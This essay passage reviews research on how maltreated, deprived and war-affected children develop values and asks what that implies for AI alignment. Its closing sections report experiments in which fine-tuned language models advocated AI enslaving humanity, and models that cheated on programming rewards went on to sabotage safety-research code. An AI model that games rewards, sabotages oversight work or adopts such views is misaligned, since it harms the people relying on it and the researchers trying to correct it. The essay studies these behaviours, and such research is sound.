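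Most of the maltreated children had lived away from home for a time, in foster care or elsewhere. Those whom the authorities removed only because of abuse or neglect had about the same arrest rates as those who stayed at home. Removal may still have helped, because the courts may have removed children from the worst homes. Children who moved three or more times had almost twice the arrest rate of those who moved less often. But they typically had records of problems such as fighting, setting fires or extreme defiance, and it is unclear whether this behaviour led to the moves or resulted from them.

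### Callousness without crime

Arrest records miss people who treat others badly without breaking the law, as well as offenders who are never caught. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others. *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) examined whether teenagers in the British study of Romanian adoptees who had these traits at about 15 also had conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression and serious rule-breaking.

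The researchers classed roughly the top fifth of scorers as callous. Of the 22 teenagers who were callous by their parents' ratings, 19 had no conduct disorder. By the teenagers' own ratings, 24 of the 25 who were callous had none.

Kumsta and colleagues found no significant association between callousness and conduct disorder, but their sample was too small to rule one out. By the parents' ratings, three of the 22 callous teenagers had conduct disorder (14%), compared with four of the other 98 (4%). Their finding that most callous teenagers have no conduct disorder is more secure, because a large British survey found the same for about 75% of highly callous children. A study that looked only for conduct disorder would have missed those children, who were less kind and helpful than others and had more trouble with their peers.

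The British study can't show how many of the adoptees were unusually callous, because its cutoff was relative to its own sample, which included adoptees born in Britain. It also doesn't clearly show that deprivation made them callous, because the callous group had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest, though the difference was close to significant.

The Bucharest foster care trial is better evidence about cause because the researchers assigned care at random. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) studied 95 children from the trial when they were nearly 13, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children who had started life in institutions were more callous on average. Among boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned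 to usual care.

The benefit seemed to depend on how foster parents responded when a boy was upset, rather than on how warm they were in general. This is plausible, since a child whom nobody comforts has little chance to learn how to comfort others. But the draw only determined which form of care a child received, not how responsive the foster parents were. A boy who rarely shows distress also gives his foster mother fewer chances to respond to it, so his callousness could be influencing her behaviour.

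In their review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report that the trial's foster care and usual care groups did not differ in average callousness scores, but that children in usual care were about seven times as likely to score above a cutoff. Foster care may have prevented the most extreme callousness without changing most children's scores much. But with only 95 children, the sevenfold difference is bound to be imprecise, and analysing boys separately gave the researchers another chance to find an effect by luck. The trial is promising evidence that early care can influence a trait closely related to values, but it needs repeating.

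Callousness may also have more than one cause. Pasalich and colleagues describe some children whose emotional reactions are weak, largely for genetic reasons, and others who react strongly but have learned to switch off their feelings after abuse or neglect. The second kind tend to be more anxious and have more serious mental health problems. Viding and McCrory, in *Why should we care about measuring callous–unemotional traits in children?*, say the Romanian adoptees' callousness may have come from deprivation rather than genetic vulnerability. If so, some children who seem indifferent may still be able to care about others. Many children in care have normal empathy for their age.

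### Former child soldiers

Child soldiers often both suffer and commit extreme violence. Since Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002, Theresa Betancourt has followed young people who were caught up in it. *The intergenerational impact of war on mental health and psychosocial wellbeing* reports that the study began with 259 former child soldiers aged 10 to 17, recruited through a centre that helped them return to civilian life. The researchers also went door to door to find others who had not been through such a programme.

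*Sierra Leone's Former Child Soldiers* (Betancourt, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) reports on 156 former child soldiers over the first two years. Those who had wounded or killed people became more hostile. Those who had survived rape were more anxious and hostile than the others, but also more confident and prosocial (inclined to help and cooperate). Those whose communities accepted them became more confident and prosocial whatever violence they had experienced, and those who stayed in school also had more prosocial attitudes.

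The results for rape survivors show that hostility and concern for others can increase together, so a low aggression score is a poor substitute for a measure of kindness. These results need to be replicated, though, because only about 19 of the 156 participants were girls. The benefit of acceptance is also uncertain, because communities may have found it easier to accept young people who were already friendly and helpful.

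Evidence from the Democratic Republic of Congo is less encouraging. Hermenau, Hecker and colleagues (2013), in *Growing up in armed groups*, interviewed 200 former fighters, some of whom had joined as children. The former child soldiers had experienced and committed more violence than those who had joined as adults, and they reported more appetitive aggression, or enjoyment of violence. Growing up in an armed group may teach children to enjoy violence, but children who already enjoyed it may have been more willing to join and stay. Among the former child soldiers, appetitive aggression was more common in those who had volunteered and those who had re-enlisted.

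### Altruism after suffering

The psychologists Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt argued in 2008 that suffering can lead people to help others, which they called "altruism born of suffering". They thought suffering was not enough by itself, and that victims were more likely to become altruistic if someone helped them at the time, if they were able to do something for themselves or others, and if they later had support and a chance to heal. Similar conditions help children recover in other ways.

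Many people who do charitable work say that their own suffering led them to it. These accounts don't show how often suffering has this effect, because studies of altruism rarely include people whom suffering made indifferent. To find out, researchers have to compare people who suffered with similar people who did not.

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies comparing people who had been more and less exposed to violence in war. Those with more exposure tended to take a larger part in community life and to behave more cooperatively. Many of the studies used experiments in which participants divided real money with someone else, so the results did not depend only on what people said about themselves.

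Exposure to wartime violence is not random, since fighters may target prominent people who were already active in their communities. Christopher Blattman's study of northern Uganda partly avoids this problem, because rebels there abducted young people with little regard to who they were. Those abducted were later more likely to vote and to become community leaders, but no more likely to take part in non-political groups.

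Some evidence suggests that the cooperation mainly benefits people's own group. In sharing experiments that Bauer and others ran in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people affected by war between about the ages of 7 and 20 were more committed to equal shares for members of their own group, but not for outsiders.

Even the more hopeful results may not apply to abused children. Villagers under attack often suffer together and can turn to each other for help, which may be why they become more cooperative. A child whose father beats him usually suffers alone, and the person hurting him is a member of his own group.

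### The upbringing of rescuers

The sociologist Samuel Oliner survived the Holocaust as a boy because a Polish peasant woman helped him after the Nazis murdered his family. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and his wife, Pearl Oliner, interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 people from similar backgrounds who had not. Rescuing Jews is a far stricter test of values than holding a job or avoiding arrest, since many rescuers risked their lives for strangers.

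The rescuers more often remembered close families and parents who explained why something was wrong instead of relying on physical punishment. Their parents had also more often taught them that they owed care to all people, not only to their own group. The non-rescuers' parents had emphasized obedience more. These results suggest that a loving home may be less likely to produce rescuers if it teaches children to care only about their own group.

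But the interviews took place some forty years after the war, and people who think of themselves as caring may also remember their parents as caring. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews in 2000 and found that people were much more likely to help if someone had asked them to, so some of the bystanders may have had good values but never faced the choice.

The Oliners also started with adults whose conduct they already knew, so they could not estimate what share of harshly treated children would have become rescuers. Their study supports the idea that good rearing makes such courage more likely, but it doesn't show that good rearing is necessary. Good rearing is also not enough, since many bystanders came from loving homes.

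### Twin studies of values and antisocial behaviour

Parents who teach kindness may also pass on genes that make kindness come more easily. Researchers try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who on average share only half of their genetic variation. They divide the differences between people into three parts: genetic influences; the shared environment, meaning whatever besides genes makes children raised in the same home alike; and everything else, including measurement error and experiences the children don't share.

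Suppose the correlation in helpfulness is 0.60 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. In the simplest model, genes account for twice the difference between these correlations, or 40% of the variation. The shared environment accounts for the rest of the identical twins' similarity, or 20%. The remaining 40% comes from influences that make identical twins differ.

Estimates of the shared environment's effect are often small. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour in 2002 and attributed about 41% of the variation to genes and 16% to the shared environment. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) studied parents' ratings of helpful and considerate behaviour in 9,319 pairs of British twins. The shared environment accounted for 47% of the variation at age two but only 3% at age seven, while the genetic share rose from 32% to 61%.

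The family's influence on religious values also seems to weaken as people grow up and can decide for themselves whether to go to church. In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as teenagers. The shared environment accounted for 56% of the variation in adolescence and 18% in adulthood.

These estimates suggest that differences between ordinary homes explain little of why some people are kinder or more antisocial than others. They don't show that children would acquire the same values without any upbringing. If every family taught its children not to hit people, the lesson could be essential but would explain none of the differences between children. Parents may also influence siblings differently, and twin studies don't count such effects as shared environment. If a harsh home affects only children with certain genes,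 the usual model counts that effect as genetic.

Twin studies are even less informative about extreme neglect, because it is rare. If neglect lowered a child's concern for others by two standard deviations, a very large effect, and happened to one child in a thousand, it would account for only about 0.4% of the variation in concern for others across the population. If it happened to one child in fifty, it would account for about 7%. Most twin samples probably contain an even smaller share of severely neglected children than the general population, since their parents are unlikely to volunteer for research. Adoption studies have a similar limitation, because agencies screen adoptive parents.

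The range of homes studied helps to reconcile the twin studies of callousness with the Bucharest trial. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues found that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous seven-year-olds and other British children, and that the shared environment had little effect. The homes in that study probably differed much less from one another than a Romanian institution differs from a good foster family. So genes can explain most of the variation in callousness among ordinary children even if severe deprivation makes some children callous.

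### Measuring values directly

The evidence on crime gives some confidence that most maltreated children do not become violent. It is much less clear how many of them care about other people as much as they would have after a better upbringing. Few of the long cohort studies measured values directly, and those that looked at crime or family life used undemanding criteria.

People may not describe their own values accurately. In the Romanian adoptees study, parents gave the teenagers an average callousness score of 26 out of 72, while the teenagers gave themselves 20. The parents may have been too harsh, but people who care little about others may also not notice it or not want to admit it. Experiments with real money avoid some of this bias, though sharing a few dollars with a stranger is a weak test of how someone will behave when behaving well requires a large sacrifice.

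Researchers could learn more by adding such experiments to existing cohorts with childhood records of maltreatment, and by asking participants' partners, colleagues and friends how the participants treat them. They would need to include people outside the participants' own group, since someone can be devoted to family and neighbours but indifferent to everyone else.

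## What human upbringing can and cannot say about AI training

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values its developers intend. Some people who work on alignment look to childhood for evidence, because growing up is the only process known to produce intelligent beings who care about others. Some of them conclude that good values develop easily, while others think this is true only of human beings, or only with a careful upbringing.

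The comparison mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and acquires most of its knowledge and abilities. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples.

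### The hopeful argument

The argument that human upbringing offers hope for AI has four steps:

1. People come to care about others mainly by learning during their own lives.
2. They often do so even after a poor upbringing.
3. AI training resembles this kind of learning.
4. AI systems may therefore acquire good values from imperfect training.

The view that people learn to care comes from shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes "shards" as influences on a person's decisions that form through reward and become active in particular situations. If a friend smiles at a joke, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to telling it. Many such moments make the person value the friendship.

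Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. They assume that genes supply a few simple rewards, such as one for tasting sugar when hungry, and that learning produces most of the brain's detailed wiring. The baby happens to sip from a pouch, tastes sugar, and becomes more likely to reach for the next pouch she sees. Once she understands that juice can be behind her, she also learns to turn around for it. The reward has strengthened habits that lead to juice, so she ends up wanting juice rather than the activity of her reward system. As an adult she would probably refuse a wire in her brain that stimulated the reward directly, since it would not get her any juice.

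In this theory, kindness develops from equally crude rewards, perhaps including one for seeing someone smile. People would therefore learn to help face to face, which would explain why most would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give as much to save a child abroad. The theory is still incomplete, and Pope and Turner admit they don't understand how simple rewards could produce, for example, embarrassment over a text message.

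Pope made the comparison with AI in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that the brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory input, guided by a smaller amount of reward learning, and that developers train language models in much the same way. When the host asked why shard theorists weren't trying to recreate human childhoods, Pope replied that current practice was already very similar to the human brain.

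No published version of the argument seems to draw on the studies of resilient children, so the claim about poor upbringings is a reconstruction. Pope and Turner come closest, noting that human learning produces people who care about each other, at least some of the time, despite large differences in culture and experience. The argument depends on a claim of this kind, because if people became decent only under excellent care, a close resemblance between children and AI systems would be a reason to worry.

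The human evidence moderately supports this claim. Most of the maltreated children in Widom's cohort were never arrested for violence. But few studies measured concern for others, and in Bucharest the boys assigned to usual care were more callous than those assigned to foster care. Nearly all of these children also had some ordinary human company. Even a badly treated child usually plays with other children and sees people thank each other for kindness and object to cruelty, so a poor upbringing can still include a lot of unplanned moral teaching.

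### What a child brings

Children may become decent so readily because they inherit drives that AI systems lack. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that children's responses to kindness and moral lessons depend on how human brains work. It gives the example of the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because people were less malleable than the planners thought.

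Yudkowsky has long compared upbringing to the cold weather that makes some animals grow a thicker coat. Cold has this effect only because the animals have inherited the means to sense it and respond to it. A lizard in the same weather grows no fur. Likewise, loving parents may bring out kindness only in a creature already built to respond to love.

This objection fits Masten's account of resilience as "ordinary magic" that depends on basic human systems, such as attachment to caregivers. If she is right, resilient children show how robust those systems are but provide little evidence about a learner that lacks them.

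Viteri claims in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training data and procedures will shape a sufficiently capable AI more than its hardware and algorithms do, and that alignment researchers should try to be good parents. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's innate drives might inform AI safety, replied that a childhood depends on what the child wants. Most children, for example, play together because they have a drive to play, without adults forcing them.

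Byrnes asked readers to imagine a system that learns to predict the next moment of video from a camera in a loving home. The loving home would not turn this system into anything like a child. When the mother begins to ask "How are you?", the system finishes her question instead of answering it. If its developers add an internal signal for hunger, the system learns to ignore it because it doesn't help predict the video.

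Viteri suggested letting the system act and then training it on what it observed, so that it would learn to keep its surroundings predictable. Another commenter pointed out that the system might do this most easily by breaking its own sensors. Byrnes is right that a good environment is not enough. His objection is less damaging to shard theory, which also assumes some inborn rewards. Its defenders add that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers choose what to reward. But nobody yet knows which rewards would reliably produce kindness, and rewarding behavior that looks kind may produce only the appearance of it.

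The objection applies less clearly to language models, because they learn from text written by people who have human drives. A model might acquire some of the results of those drives without the drives themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. The analogy is weaker for kindness, because people would benefit from a system that treated them considerately in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, whether or not it felt anything. The practical danger is that imitation may fail in situations unlike the training data.

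Viteri also argues that capable minds will tend to converge on similar values. If octopuses ever invented language models, he writes, they would first have had to cooperate on a vast scale to build computers and a global economy, and that cooperation would have given them fairly human values. But he expects this convergence to happen too slowly in AI, which could become able to destroy people before it becomes wise. So even if he is right, developers can't rely on AI developing good values in time.

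### Genes and values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized shard theory in 2022 for treating the newborn mind as too close to a blank slate. He pointed out that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, that the shared family environment explains little of the difference between people, and that genes influence structure throughout the brain. If people built their values mostly from experience, he argued, genetic influence should fade as they grow up, but for many traits it increases.

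Pope replied that he expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is mainly about how genes do this. Each person learns the idea of death and stores it in a slightly different set of brain cells, so genes can't connect those cells to fear in advance. But genes can make a simple reward stronger or help one part of the brain learn faster. Two people who differ in these ways may then learn different values from similar experiences. Turner compared this with mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built mathematics into the brain.

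Miller thought this argument would also imply that genes can't build organs as complex as the heart and the retina, which they do. But a retina develops in a predictable place, while the location of a learned idea varies from person to person. To explain why genetic influence might increase with age, Byrnes suggested that someone with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian politics may not show it until she leaves a sheltered home and hears arguments that appeal to her.

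These replies are a reasonable defence of shard theory, because high heritability doesn't show that a value is built in. They give less support to the hopeful argument. Twin studies suggest that differences between ordinary homes have little effect on how antisocial people become, which suggests that an upbringing doesn't have to be precise to work. But if this is because inherited rewards guide most children towards similar values, developers can't assume that imprecise training will work as well for an AI system without those rewards.

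### Decency among people of similar power

People also have practical reasons to be decent. *niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people can often detect cheaters and those who only pretend to care, and that such people do worse as a result. Other critics of the comparison add that this incentive depends on people having roughly similar power. Someone who had been able since childhood to destroy anyone who opposed him might have learned very different values. Most people also care much less about animals, which can't retaliate, than about each other.

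Defenders of shard theory reply that some people care about creatures far weaker than themselves. Many vegans give up meat for the sake of animals that will never repay them. These defenders conclude that human learning can produce such concern and that researchers should find out how. Turner argues that people are shaped by the reward in their own brains, and that other people's power matters only because it affects that reward. Developers could reward an AI for considerate behaviour even if nobody could punish the AI. Pope compares this with flight, in which aeroplanes use the same principles as birds to lift a ton, which no bird can do.

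The people who hid Jews from the Nazis are better evidence than vegans, because they took great risks for people who were largely at their mercy. But rescuers were rare, and they remembered close families and parents who had explained right and wrong more often than non-rescuers did. The resilience cohorts provide hardly any evidence of how people behave when they have nothing to lose by behaving badly. Researchers recorded whether cohort members kept their jobs and marriages and stayed out of prison, so nearly everyone they classed as successful had something to lose. No cohort member has been in the position of an AI system that its developers could no longer correct.

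### Deliberate rearing

Other writers take the opposite lesson from childhood, that good values require deliberate care. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that parents, grandparents and teachers already deal with an alignment problem. Each generation, she says, has to pass on its values to intelligent and independent beings, who will face new conditions and may need to change or reject those values. Carers manage this by giving children a protected place to experiment. They come to treat the child's interests as their own, rather than bargaining as they would with another adult. Gopnik wrote the column in the days of GPT-3, when she thought fully autonomous robots were still far off, but she thinks that if autonomous AI ever arrives, people will have to care for it and help it form its own goals.

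Many alignment researchers would see the freedom to reject one's parents' values as a danger in an AI. Pope gave this freedom as a reason not to copy the brain more closely. He told AXRP that a person can think her way to a completely different moral philosophy without anyone noticing, whereas GPT-4 changes only when its developers train it on text they can inspect. Gopnik's comparison therefore works best for an AI that people want to be independent, and is less useful to developers who want a system to keep the values they gave it.

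Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, have a more specific proposal for language models. They object that developers give a model its abilities first and add values afterwards, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a model learned values along with everything else:

- A single "I" would encounter all the material. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with the "I" sitting down to read it.
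- Facts would arrive as experiences, such as a kind grandfather teaching forestry and the importance of looking after the land.
- The "I" would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- The material would become gradually harder, from simple definitions of honesty to the history of corruption and then to ethical dilemmas in medicine and law.
- All of it would reflect the chosen values from the first word.

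An existing model, the teacher, would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily corrupt today's models, but argue that this wouldn't matter if nobody tried to corrupt the teacher while it worked. Their argument addresses sabotage, but a teacher could also pass on faults its developers had never noticed.

The proposal includes no experiments, and Aydin and colleagues accept that early training may not solve alignment alone. Companies may also prefer a neutral model that they can adapt to many products. *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't explain how anyone could inspect or check the values a model had absorbed. The preschool trials also suggest caution. Tennessee's programme resembled Perry's in outline but didn't have the same effect, and text about a grandfather is much less like a real grandfather than the two programmes were like each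 other.

### Experiments with bad training data

Researchers cannot ethically assign children to bad upbringings, but they can train a language model on bad data and compare the result with the original model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

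The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for the main test. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct.

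The same code did almost no damage when the user in the examples said he needed it for a class on computer security. The model's later behaviour therefore depended on what the flawed code implied about the assistant, as well as on the code itself. A rough human parallel is two boys who learn to pick locks, one from a locksmith and the other from a burglar.

GPT-4o had already been trained, so the experiment was more like sending a well brought-up adult to work for a dishonest software company than like an upbringing. Few adults would start recommending the enslavement of humanity as a result, so the model's values seem more fragile than most people's. Even so, at least four in five answers were acceptable.

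Researchers have offered two explanations for the spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the internal structures behind a model's earlier alignment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes another theory, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. Fine-tuning on flawed code might bring out a malicious character instead. The explanations are compatible, since weakening the assistant could make another character more likely to appear.

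In this case the damage was easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that further training on about 120 examples of secure code returned a model like Betley's to almost no misaligned answers. By comparison, many of the long-deprived Romanian adoptees still had problems as adults despite years of family care. Easy repair helps a developer who has noticed the damage, but it doesn't make the model resilient in the psychologists' sense, because a small amount of bad training was enough to disrupt its good behaviour, which returned only after someone intervened.

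Repair can also be incomplete. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks to earn rewards. The cheating led to wider misconduct. In one test, a model sabotaged code meant for safety research in 12% of attempts. Standard alignment training made the model behave well in conversations, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. Tests limited to conversations would therefore have missed it.

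This fine-tuning experiment comes closest to learning as shard theory describes it, because the model learned from rewards for its own actions. The incomplete repair fits the theory well, since training in conversations should mainly affect behaviour in conversations. The spread of misconduct from cheating to sabotage fits less well, because shards should be most active in situations like those that formed them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also prevented the spread with documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general. That agrees with the result for the security class.

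Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the effects of a childhood, because they changed the text used to pretrain models. Their models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Adding artificial documents about badly behaved AI made the models misbehave more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

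These results count against the idea that a model will form good values regardless of its early training data. However, the documents were about AI systems, so the experiment is like raising children on stories about how children like them turn out. It tests the effect of expectations, which are only one part of an upbringing, and provides little evidence about anything comparable to neglect or a caring adult.

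Pretraining also affects reward models, which developers use to score another model's answers during post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models take on values from the pretrained models they are built from, and that these values are hard to override. Enough data on people's preferences can narrow the resulting differences between reward models. Undoing the effects of pretraining may therefore take far more than the 120 examples that repaired the damage from flawed code. The two results can't be compared directly, however, because the studies used different models and measures.
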